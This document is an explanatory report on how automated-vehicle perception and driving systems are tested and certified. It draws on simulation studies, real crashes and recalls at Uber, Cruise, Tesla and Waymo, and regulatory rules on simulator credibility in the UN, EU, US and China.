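Developers often look for gaps in the training data, hoping they will show where the network is weak. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) tested this idea in the CARLA simulator. They extended CARLA to record every pedestrian's age, skin colour and clothing, then trained a pixel-labelling network five times on 7,394 daytime images. They placed each of CARLA's 26 pedestrian models at the same spot, 12 metres ahead of the car, and measured how well the network outlined it.

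The network outlined two adult pedestrian models about equally well, although one appeared much less often in the training images. It did worse on a child model that appeared about as often as the more common adult, so developers who only counted training examples would have looked for a problem with the rarer adult instead of the child. The child models are roughly half as tall as the adults and fill fewer pixels, which may explain the difference, but the paper calls for more experiments.

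The effect was much larger when a condition was missing from the training images altogether. They contained no night scenes, and all the pedestrian models scored worse in a night test. For every child model, the overlap with the true outline fell below 5%. The drop in score also varied among adult models that had scored well by day, so the daytime results did not predict which models would be hardest to detect at night.

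The study covers one network design and one small simulated town, so its ranking of pedestrians may not hold elsewhere. It still shows that developers have to measure performance for each group, because they cannot infer it from the composition of the data. Gannamaneni and colleagues add that it may be impossible to list every relevant property. For example, differences that a test attributes to age may be due to height.

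### Neuron coverage

Testers can also measure how much of the network a test set exercises, instead of listing road conditions. A neuron is a small computing unit in the network that outputs a number. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. In a network of four neurons, if one image activates neurons A and B and another activates B and C, coverage is 75%.

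The idea of checking which neurons the tests activate comes from conventional software, where testers check that every line of a program has run at least once, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that never ran. In a neural network, a wrong output usually results from many neurons together, and each of them also contributes to correct outputs. Activating a neuron once therefore shows little about whether it will contribute to an error in another image.

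The experimental evidence on neuron coverage is also unfavourable. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test sets designed to raise neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and were more biased towards particular outputs. This counts against treating high coverage as evidence of safety, though the measure could still be useful for selecting recorded scenes, because the study used artificially altered inputs.

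### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 is the standard for hazards that arise without any broken component, such as a camera system that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in glare. It divides driving situations into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses on a clear day, and tests show that the car stops | Low sun hides pedestrians at certain junctions, and developers know it |
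| Unknown | An unfamiliar vehicle appears that nobody tested, and the car handles it | An object that no developer thought of confuses the detector |

Developers can reduce the known hazardous area by improving the car or by excluding hazardous situations from the ODD. They can reduce the unknown hazardous area only by discovering the situations in it, through random driving, searches or expert analysis. Parameter coverage measures progress through the known situations but does not show how large the unknown areas are.

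According to the long-tail argument, the unknown hazardous area may hardly shrink even when developers keep finding hazards. Imagine two cars that each meet a hazard they cannot handle once per million miles. The developers discover every kind of hazard the first time it occurs and repair it perfectly:

| | Few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 10 million miles | 100 billion miles |
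| Kinds repaired after 50 million miles | About 10 | About 50 |
| Hazard rate that remains | 0.7% of the original | 99.95% of the original |

The second developer fixes five times as many kinds of hazard but gains almost nothing. Conventional software can also have a long tail of rare faults. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Traffic may be worse because it also changes, so some hazards arise only after testing ends.

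Nobody knows in advance which column a real car resembles, but the test record provides some evidence. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next hazard is of a new kind roughly equals the share of past encounters whose kind occurred only once. In the second column, nearly all the encounters are one-offs, so the next hazard will almost certainly be of a new kind. In the first, most kinds have occurred several times, and the estimate is below 1%. The calculation needs a random sample of drives and a consistent rule for when two hazards are of the same kind.

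### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, argues that the robotaxi industry has no scientific method for proving its cars safe. In an interview with the Chinese business news service Yicai (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*), he responded to American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, which he considers meaningless as proof.

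His first reason is that a simulated mile has no fixed value. A company would have to relate it to real miles and state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. His more fundamental reason is that engineers need a coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests include every possible dangerous situation. He argues that such criteria exist for conventional software but that nobody has established one for automated vehicles. Testing driving skills separately does not solve this. He counts about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, which engineers can verify one at a time, but they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. There are 15³ = 3,375 sequences of just three manoeuvres, before any variation in weather or traffic.

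Sifakis is chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company with its own robotaxi plans, so he has an interest in how the industry demonstrates safety. His criticism of raw mileage is still sound. Driving 10 billion simulated miles without an accident would put an upper bound of 3 per 10 billion miles on the accident rate, about 36 times lower than the death rate alone for human driving. The bound would apply to real roads only if the simulated miles were a random sample of real driving and the simulator reproduced the car's failures. Another billion miles adds almost no evidence if most of the mileage is on the same easy streets.

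Supporters of scenario-based evidence can answer the demand for complete coverage, and Zhao and colleagues supply the formula. Let eᵢ be the share of driving that belongs to scenario class i, and fᵢ the car's failure rate in that class. The overall failure rate is then

F = Σ eᵢ fᵢ.

To estimate this sum, testers need the exposure eᵢ from real traffic and enough tests in each class to estimate fᵢ, but they don't have to try every dangerous situation. This also meets Sifakis's first demand, since the exposures tie simulated tests to real driving. Coverage criteria don't provide a failure rate even for conventional software. Zhao and colleagues note that estimating the failure rate of such software after full coverage is a well-known open problem.

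The difficulty moves to the situations that belong to no class. In this invented example, the last row contains everything that nobody listed:

| Scenario class | Share of drives | Failure rate in the class | Failures per 10 million drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 98.89% | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Low sun on a wet road | 0.1% | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
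| Unlisted | 0.01% | Unknown | Unknown |

The listed classes contribute 4 failures per 10 million drives. If the car fails in 1% of unlisted situations, those situations add another 10, and the total of 14 is 3.5 times the figure that the tests support.

Testers can put an upper limit on this term without knowing what the unlisted situations are. If 3 million randomly chosen real drives include no unlisted situation, the rule of three puts the share of such drives below one in a million. They would contribute at most 10 failures per 10 million drives, even if the car failed every time. Human drivers could record the drives, so testers could do the check without endangering anyone or repeating it after each software update. But it requires millions of recordings and a reliable way to recognise unlisted situations, and it becomes outdated when traffic changes.

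The estimated failure rates of the listed classes must also be accurate, and a simulator that makes the vehicle look safer than it is would lower them all. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical test for certifying a simulator. In their example, 500 real scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points but reaches only 83%. An improved simulator, with 58 near misses, passes. The 2-point tolerance is more than half of the real near-miss rate. The method is also of little use for crashes that occur once in a million drives, because 500 real scenarios would almost certainly contain none. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and would add evidence about the simulator's physics and development.

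Sifakis is right that a mileage total proves little, but bounding the failure rate does not require complete coverage. A developer can support such a bound by publishing the exposure and failure rate for each class of scenario, along with a limit on the remainder outside the listed classes. Zhao and colleagues concede that current scenario-based testing has no sound rule for when to stop and no estimate of the remaining risk.

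## What vehicles on public roads have shown

A vehicle's failures in service can reveal what earlier validation missed. In the United States, much of the public evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and investigates possible defects, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of individual accidents. Manufacturers must also report each recall to NHTSA, and for an automated vehicle a recall is often just a software update.

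These records seldom contain detection scores, but in the better-documented cases they show whether a car failed to detect something or detected it and reacted wrongly.

### Tempe and San Francisco

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unidentified object and a bicycle. Whenever the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. The developers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software identified a collision course 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed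 it to do to avoid braking for false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone.

A test that checked only whether the sensors had found an object would have passed most of those frames. The failure was in classification, tracking and the decision to wait. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, but the car dragged her about 20 feet when it started to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after a similar crash.

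### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system, so a person has to supervise it. It perceives the road through cameras alone. A separate function, the degradation detection system, is meant to warn the driver when the cameras no longer have a clear view.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

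Perception therefore failed in two ways in those further crashes. The network missed the vehicle, and the function that should have reported poor visibility warned late or not at all. Fog and a low sun were also the most harmful weather and light conditions in the stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues. Those tests used other networks and appeared after the crashes, so they were not predictions, but they suggest that a fairly simple simulation can identify the conditions that warrant concern.

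Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it says eliminates the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

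That month NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency had announced no outcome by early December 2026.

Whether Tesla had tested these conditions adequately is still unclear. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked the company for:

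- the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data
- the counts of correct and false alarms from the degradation detection system
- the greatest distance at which FSD detects objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight
- any validation in poor visibility before and after the change to cameras alone
- the reasons for a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

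The first three would help distinguish a gap in the test data from a badly chosen alarm threshold. The last concerns the driver, since even a correct detection of poor visibility is of little use if the driver does not notice the warning.

### Four Waymo recalls

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver and combine cameras with lidar and radar. Four of the company's recalls involve failures at different points between the sensors and the brakes:

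| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with barriers, no injuries | Detection or response, not settled |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped for a bus, then drove on too early | Prediction and planning |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | A car detected flood water and slowed but did not stop | Response |
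| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 cars entered construction zones | Recognition, priorities or both |

The cause in the first case remains unclear. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions either to how the system detected the barriers or to how it responded to them, and leaves the field for the cause blank. A chain across a driveway is thin and may return few laser pulses, so a detection failure is plausible. It is equally possible that the car detected the chain but treated it as something it could drive through. Waymo had already identified such barriers as a weakness when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. This was a known hazard under ISO 21448, and the cars kept driving while the company worked on it. The first collision happened in December 2022, and the improved software reached the whole fleet two years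 later.

The clearest planning failure happened on a flooded road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied car that detected water that might be too deep, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and drove on at reduced speed. Because the car had already detected the water, a perfect perception score would not have prevented this. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

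Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives a definite cause for the construction-zone incidents in Phoenix but not for those in the San Francisco Bay Area. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs because they did not recognise them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put countermeasures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says these cars may have failed to recognise the zone or may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, but it does not choose between the two causes.

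Seven such failures in one day also show why miles from the same fleet are not independent trials. The cars run the same driving system, so one unfamiliar closure can cause a failure in every car that reaches it. The later software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one.

### The school-bus fault and its repair

American drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how its cars came to break this rule:

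1. The software already contained a rule that the car should not block priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September.
3. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
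4. It then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

On this account, the sensors and the detector worked, and the fault arose because a change in one part of the software triggered an unchanged rule in another part. Testing only the accuracy of the new method's predictions could easily miss this. A closed-loop test with a stopped school bus might have found it if the scenario also made the car appear to be in the way. Waymo has not published which school-bus scenarios it ran before the August release.

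Random test driving would not have reliably found the fault. Waymo knows of 12 citations related to it, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If every violation had led to a citation, a million miles of test driving would have had a 43% chance of encountering no violations. Uncited violations would make the fault easier to find, but developers rarely drive a million test miles for each release.

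Waymo installed a software correction between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that month after the updates.

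One later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin in clear daylight on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

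There was good reason for the car to stay where it was, but a remote worker gave the wrong answer to its query about whether the lights were flashing. The query suggests that the software had not determined this itself, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. A simulation would miss this kind of failure unless it included the errors of remote staff as well as the driving software.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had reported the repair complete. Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête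 sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That period included the summer holiday, when few school buses run.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo has published the largest comparison of crash rates between its own driverless cars and human drivers. It covers 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, and counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

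The company reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The same calculation for the other categories gives these approximate rates:

| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
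| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.60 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Any injury | 0.68 | 3.78 | 82% | 79–84% |

The intervals are also approximate. They are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes alone, as if each crash were independent and the human rate were known exactly, so the true uncertainty is larger. The first row is based on only three crashes.

An earlier Waymo paper, accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*, broke down the results from 56.7 million miles by type of crash. Waymo summarises them as 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

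Critics have mostly questioned what the comparison covers. According to Quartz (2026), the research has been peer reviewed, but analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The choice of roads also affects the baseline. An earlier version of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets, but some of its cars now also use freeways, where crash rates per mile are different. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars without automatic braking, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

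These objections limit how far the result applies, but they are unlikely to account for all of the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because the baseline would have to be more than five times too high. Comparing death rates would still require far more miles of driving.

The figures describe whole vehicles in their present service areas, across many software versions. These vehicles combine perception with maps, cautious planning and remote assistance, which can keep the crash rate low even if the detector has serious weaknesses. None of the 16 collisions with gates and chains injured anyone, and Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so neither defect would have appeared in a table of injury crashes.

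The table also does not show whether a crash was avoidable. NHTSA records that a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026. Waymo cited the reduced impact speed as evidence of a safety benefit. According to Education Week (2026), NHTSA is investigating how the car is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether it keeps to the speed limit.

### Predictions checked against the road

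The most useful evidence would compare the failure rate a developer predicted before release with the rate the fleet later experienced. Very few such comparisons are public, and none of the recall reports above contains one.

A fleet could test such a prediction quickly. Suppose a developer predicts at most one violation in 10,000 encounters with school buses, and its cars meet 3,000 buses a week. If the prediction is right, the expected number of violations in ten weeks is at most three. If there were twelve, the developer should conclude that its tests underestimated the violation rate, because the chance of at least that many would be only about 1 in 14,000 if the prediction were right. This works only if the developer records every encounter as well as every violation.

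The school-bus repair comes closest to a real example. Incidents continued after the repair passed validation, which suggests that the tests did not represent the whole problem. This does not prove that the simulator was wrong, because the repair may have removed the fault it targeted while other causes, such as the remote assistant's answer, remained. Waymo has not published the number of simulated encounters or the pass mark, so outsiders cannot determine which explanation is correct.

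The construction zones are a weaker example because the new failures, which came within a month of the first countermeasures, occurred in another city and involved a different kind of closure. Tesla already knew the circumstances of the nine crashes when it estimated that its update might have affected three of them. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the expected and actual reductions in crashes from each relevant update. If the answers become public, they would provide the missing comparison.

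### Gaps in the public record

Most of this evidence comes after a crash or a traffic violation. If a detector misses a pedestrian who steps back in time, crash tables do not include the error, although the same error could kill someone another day. The company may find the event in its own logs, as Waymo did with the first known school-bus case, for which nobody issued a citation.

Counts from different companies are also hard to compare. Waymo owns its cars and can examine their recordings. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A longer list of known failures may therefore reflect better monitoring. Legal reporting requirements also depend on the type of system.

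Companies can withhold the details that would distinguish a perception failure from a planning failure. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in two fatal American crashes, a Tesla with driver assistance engaged was standing still in a live traffic lane, and that Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with redacted federal records. A car might have stopped because it detected an obstacle that was not there, failed to detect the lane or got no response from its driver. Each cause would call for a different test, and the public reports do not show which one the developer should have run.

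## What standards and approval rules ask of simulated evidence

In the European Union, Japan and other places with type approval, an authority assesses each vehicle type against the rules before it goes on sale. The authority can demand the developer's test records, which outsiders rarely see. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts afterwards if it finds a defect. New United Nations rules give both systems a common set of requirements for automated driving. These rules let manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulator is credible.

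### The two UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, voted for two rules on automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and these countries recognise each other's approvals under it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a separate agreement that also includes countries that use self-certification. GTR 26 binds manufacturers only in countries that write it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so notifies WP.29 and gives the reason, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

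Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object from the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

Both rules require a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stops for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. The evidence could be 50,000 simulated encounters, 40 on a test track and 300 recorded on public roads. The manufacturer has to explain why these are enough and why the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

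Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world testing, but the rules contain few fixed pass marks. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods.

### How a manufacturer shows that a simulator is credible

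An earlier model for the credibility assessment is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. UN guidelines on automated driving followed in 2024. That July, a working paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) proposed turning the guidelines' advice on simulation into binding provisions for the two new rules.

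The EU regulation sets out the assessment in detail. The manufacturer has to:

1. Keep every simulator version that produced data for certification, and trace each result to its version.
2. Document the skills of the people who validate the simulator and of those who use it.
3. Record the data used to calibrate and validate the models, and show that they cover what the simulator is meant to imitate.
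4. State the simulator's purpose, assumptions and limits, and justify the tolerated difference between simulation and reality.
5. Assess how badly people could be hurt if the simulator were wrong, and how much the automated driving system depends on its results. This decides which models need the full assessment.
6. Check the code and the numerical errors, look for input combinations that cause unrealistic behaviour, and carry out a sensitivity analysis.
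7. Compare the simulator with reality, using chosen scenarios, measures and thresholds.
8. Estimate the uncertainty of the inputs, the parameters and the model structure, calculate its effect on the results, and add safety margins where necessary.
9. Submit all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests of its own.

Like the radar study by Ngo and colleagues, the sensitivity analysis in step 6 concerns the simulator. It identifies the settings, such as camera exposure or tyre grip, that most affect the simulated results, so that the manufacturer can calibrate them carefully. It does not rank fog, darkness and low sun by their effect on the detector. The regulation gives perturbing the model's parameters as an example of a suitable technique, so varying one setting at a time might be accepted, even though that method misses interactions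 between settings.

Step 7 requires a comparison of the simulation with reality but lets the manufacturer decide most of the details. The regulation lists detection rate, speed over time and the start of braking as possible measures. The manufacturer may validate separate models, the simulated vehicle, the simulated sensors, the integrated system, or several of these, and also sets the threshold for agreement.

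Suppose a manufacturer tolerates a difference of 2 percentage points in the detection rate. If the detector finds 98% of pedestrians in real scenes and 99% in the matching simulated ones, the simulator passes. But the detector misses 2% of the real pedestrians and only 1% of the simulated ones, so the simulator understates the miss rate by half. A threshold for the relative difference in miss rates, or for the share of real misses that recur in simulation, would expose the problem.

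Step 8 suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible. This can reveal uncertainty, but agreement between simulators does not show that either is right.

### Where the EU rules set numbers

Some of the EU's test scenarios have fixed values. The car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid, so this is partly a test for false alarms. It must also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² or more. These values concern driving behaviour, and the regulation sets no minimum detection rate for the perception network.

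A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for overall risk, though manufacturers may use other measures. Showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years, so manufacturers have to rely on other evidence, including simulation.

A numerical requirement can depend heavily on the manufacturer, as in an amendment for automated valet parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits cars using automated valet parking to 30 km/h and requires them to stop for the "smallest relevant object". Testers place this object in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user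 that the system can detect. A car that cannot detect a crawling child could therefore pass these tests with a larger dummy, unless the authority objected to the specification or asked for additional scenarios.

The amendment leaves the credibility assessment unchanged. It prepares for unlimited registrations of vehicles with automated valet parking, whereas the EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year.

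After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on safety-relevant events, per hour or kilometre driven. It must show that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale. The American recall reports lack this comparison. Under the regulation, the annual reports go to authorities and the Commission, so outsiders may never see the results.

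### ISO/PAS 34506

ISO published the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments in October 2026. ISO/PAS 34506 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists its three levels:

| Level | What an assessor would examine |
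|---|---|
| Performance | How well the simulated results match a reference, such as track tests |
| Development process | How the developer specified, built, checked and updated the environment |
| Use | Whether the testers use it for suitable purposes and within its limits |

The second column explains the three headings in plain language. All three levels matter because a simulator that reproduces braking accurately can still give misleading results when used to test cameras in fog.

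The specification can support an application under Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. It covers open-loop and closed-loop tests. According to the scope published by ISO (2026), it does not apply to the assessment of individual models, such as sensor models, or to the performance of the driving system. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that the simulated camera behaves like the real one.

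Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, who co-led the work, also co-wrote the study by Safaei and colleagues on outputs that match but are based on different evidence. Few approval rules cover what a network bases its output on, and that study does not yet support setting a pass mark for it.

### Standards for the data and the network

Credible images are of little use if the developer chose the test data badly. Three voluntary documents deal more directly with data and learned components. ISO 21448 sets out four areas of known and unknown hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision.

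| Document | Training and test data | Perception network | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Guidance on data for machine learning; tests must address known and unknown hazards | Find the conditions, such as glare, that trigger dangerous errors | The developer sets an acceptance criterion and derives test targets from it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for datasets, look for gaps and labelling errors, and keep test data independent | Derive the network's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, and argue that it meets them | The developer sets them |
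| UL 4600 | Argue that the data suit the intended use and that test data are independent of training data | Address unfamiliar inputs, brittleness and changes after retraining | No general pass mark; the developer chooses and tracks safety indicators |

All three require reasons more often than fixed results. This suits the field, because the right number depends on the road, the speed and the rest of the vehicle, but it makes approval depend heavily on how critically the assessor reads the argument. For example, a developer might call a test set independent because it shares no frames or drives with the training set. This is true of the original NAVSIM split, yet most of its test scenes are close to places in the training data. An assessor who checks only for duplicate frames would accept the developer's claim, while one who knows the results of Poh and colleagues would ask for a geographic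 split.

ISO 26262 also requires developers to specify how they use each software tool in the test chain and to show that the tool meets that specification, according to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*. This can catch a scoring program that miscounts missed pedestrians, but it does not show that a detector responds to simulated fog as it would to real fog.

### China's mandatory standard

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national safety standard for automated driving, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). It applies to systems that drive themselves within set conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over (levels 3 and 4). TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects the standard covers, which is relevant to failures like the one in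 Austin, where Waymo's remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

China's representative told the UN working group in January that the national rule builds on the draft of GTR 26 and adds more detailed provisions. IGARR's *China* (2026), written in March before the final text appeared, describes both conformity tests and an assessment of the safety case. A draft revision of China's road traffic law would add a test, by a qualified testing institution, of compliance with traffic rules. China therefore appears to place more weight on prescribed tests than the UN rules do, although it also requires a safety case.

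The Chinese researchers 张, 吕 and colleagues (2026) also propose a scheme for assessing simulator credibility, in *Simulation Credibility Assessment System for Type Approval of Autonomous Driving Products*. Its four parts (management, analysis, verification and validation) closely match the main steps of the EU assessment.

Joseph Sifakis, who objects to mileage totals as proof of safety, prefers the Chinese approach. He told 肖 that American companies publish their own statistics without clear rules for proving safety. He thinks China's rules and compliance tests may slow the technology but will be an advantage in the long run.

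### The United States

The United States helped write GTR 26 but has no binding federal rule on simulator credibility. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. The possible chapters include safety cases and "Verification and Validation with Advanced Testing Methodologies", according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The agency is accepting comments until 31 July 2027, so final guidance is unlikely before then.

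American law makes the UN approach hard to adopt. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, supports GTR 26 but points out that federal safety standards must be objective and measurable. Manufacturers must be able to determine for themselves whether a vehicle complies. The alliance argues that driving "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" is not yet measurable, because nobody has defined how well such a driver performs.

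It also calls the simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive", because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff, yet it finds no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Both criticisms can hold, because a rule can prescribe the paperwork in detail and leave the required result open. The missing benchmark is the more serious problem for safety, because even careful manufacturers cannot tell when to stop testing, and a careless one can argue that it has done enough.

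The alliance wants regulators to focus on safety outcomes and leave the methods to manufacturers. This would be hard to enforce for rare failures before a vehicle goes on sale, because measuring those outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Until those miles have been driven, an authority can judge only the tests and the process behind them.

### Why approval for driving does not cover perception

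A simulator that is accurate enough for vehicle motion or planning may not be accurate enough for perception. The EU regulation supports this distinction because its credibility assessment is meant to define "the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used". Evidence about braking distances cannot show that camera images fall within that envelope. In the small-car experiments by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, for example, realistic motion did not remove the camera network's false alarms.

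The regulation does not explicitly require a manufacturer to compare the perception network's responses to matched real and simulated scenes, and detection rate is only an optional measure. An authority can insist on such a comparison by finding the manufacturer's scope or justification inadequate, but its staff must know enough about perception to ask for one.

Retraining the perception network creates another gap. The manufacturer must track every version of the simulator, but whether simulated images are good enough also depends on the network that processes them. A retrained network may be affected by a flaw in the simulated road texture that did not affect the old one. The regulation allows manufacturers to carry over results from earlier credibility assessments, which is reasonable for a model of the brakes but risky for a camera model after the network has changed.

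An authority could address both problems by requesting paired results for the network version it is approving, reported separately for conditions such as fog, glare and darkness. The results should include the share of real failures that the simulator reproduced. This requires no new measure of fidelity, but the manufacturer would need enough real failures to test against.

### Generated and reconstructed scenes

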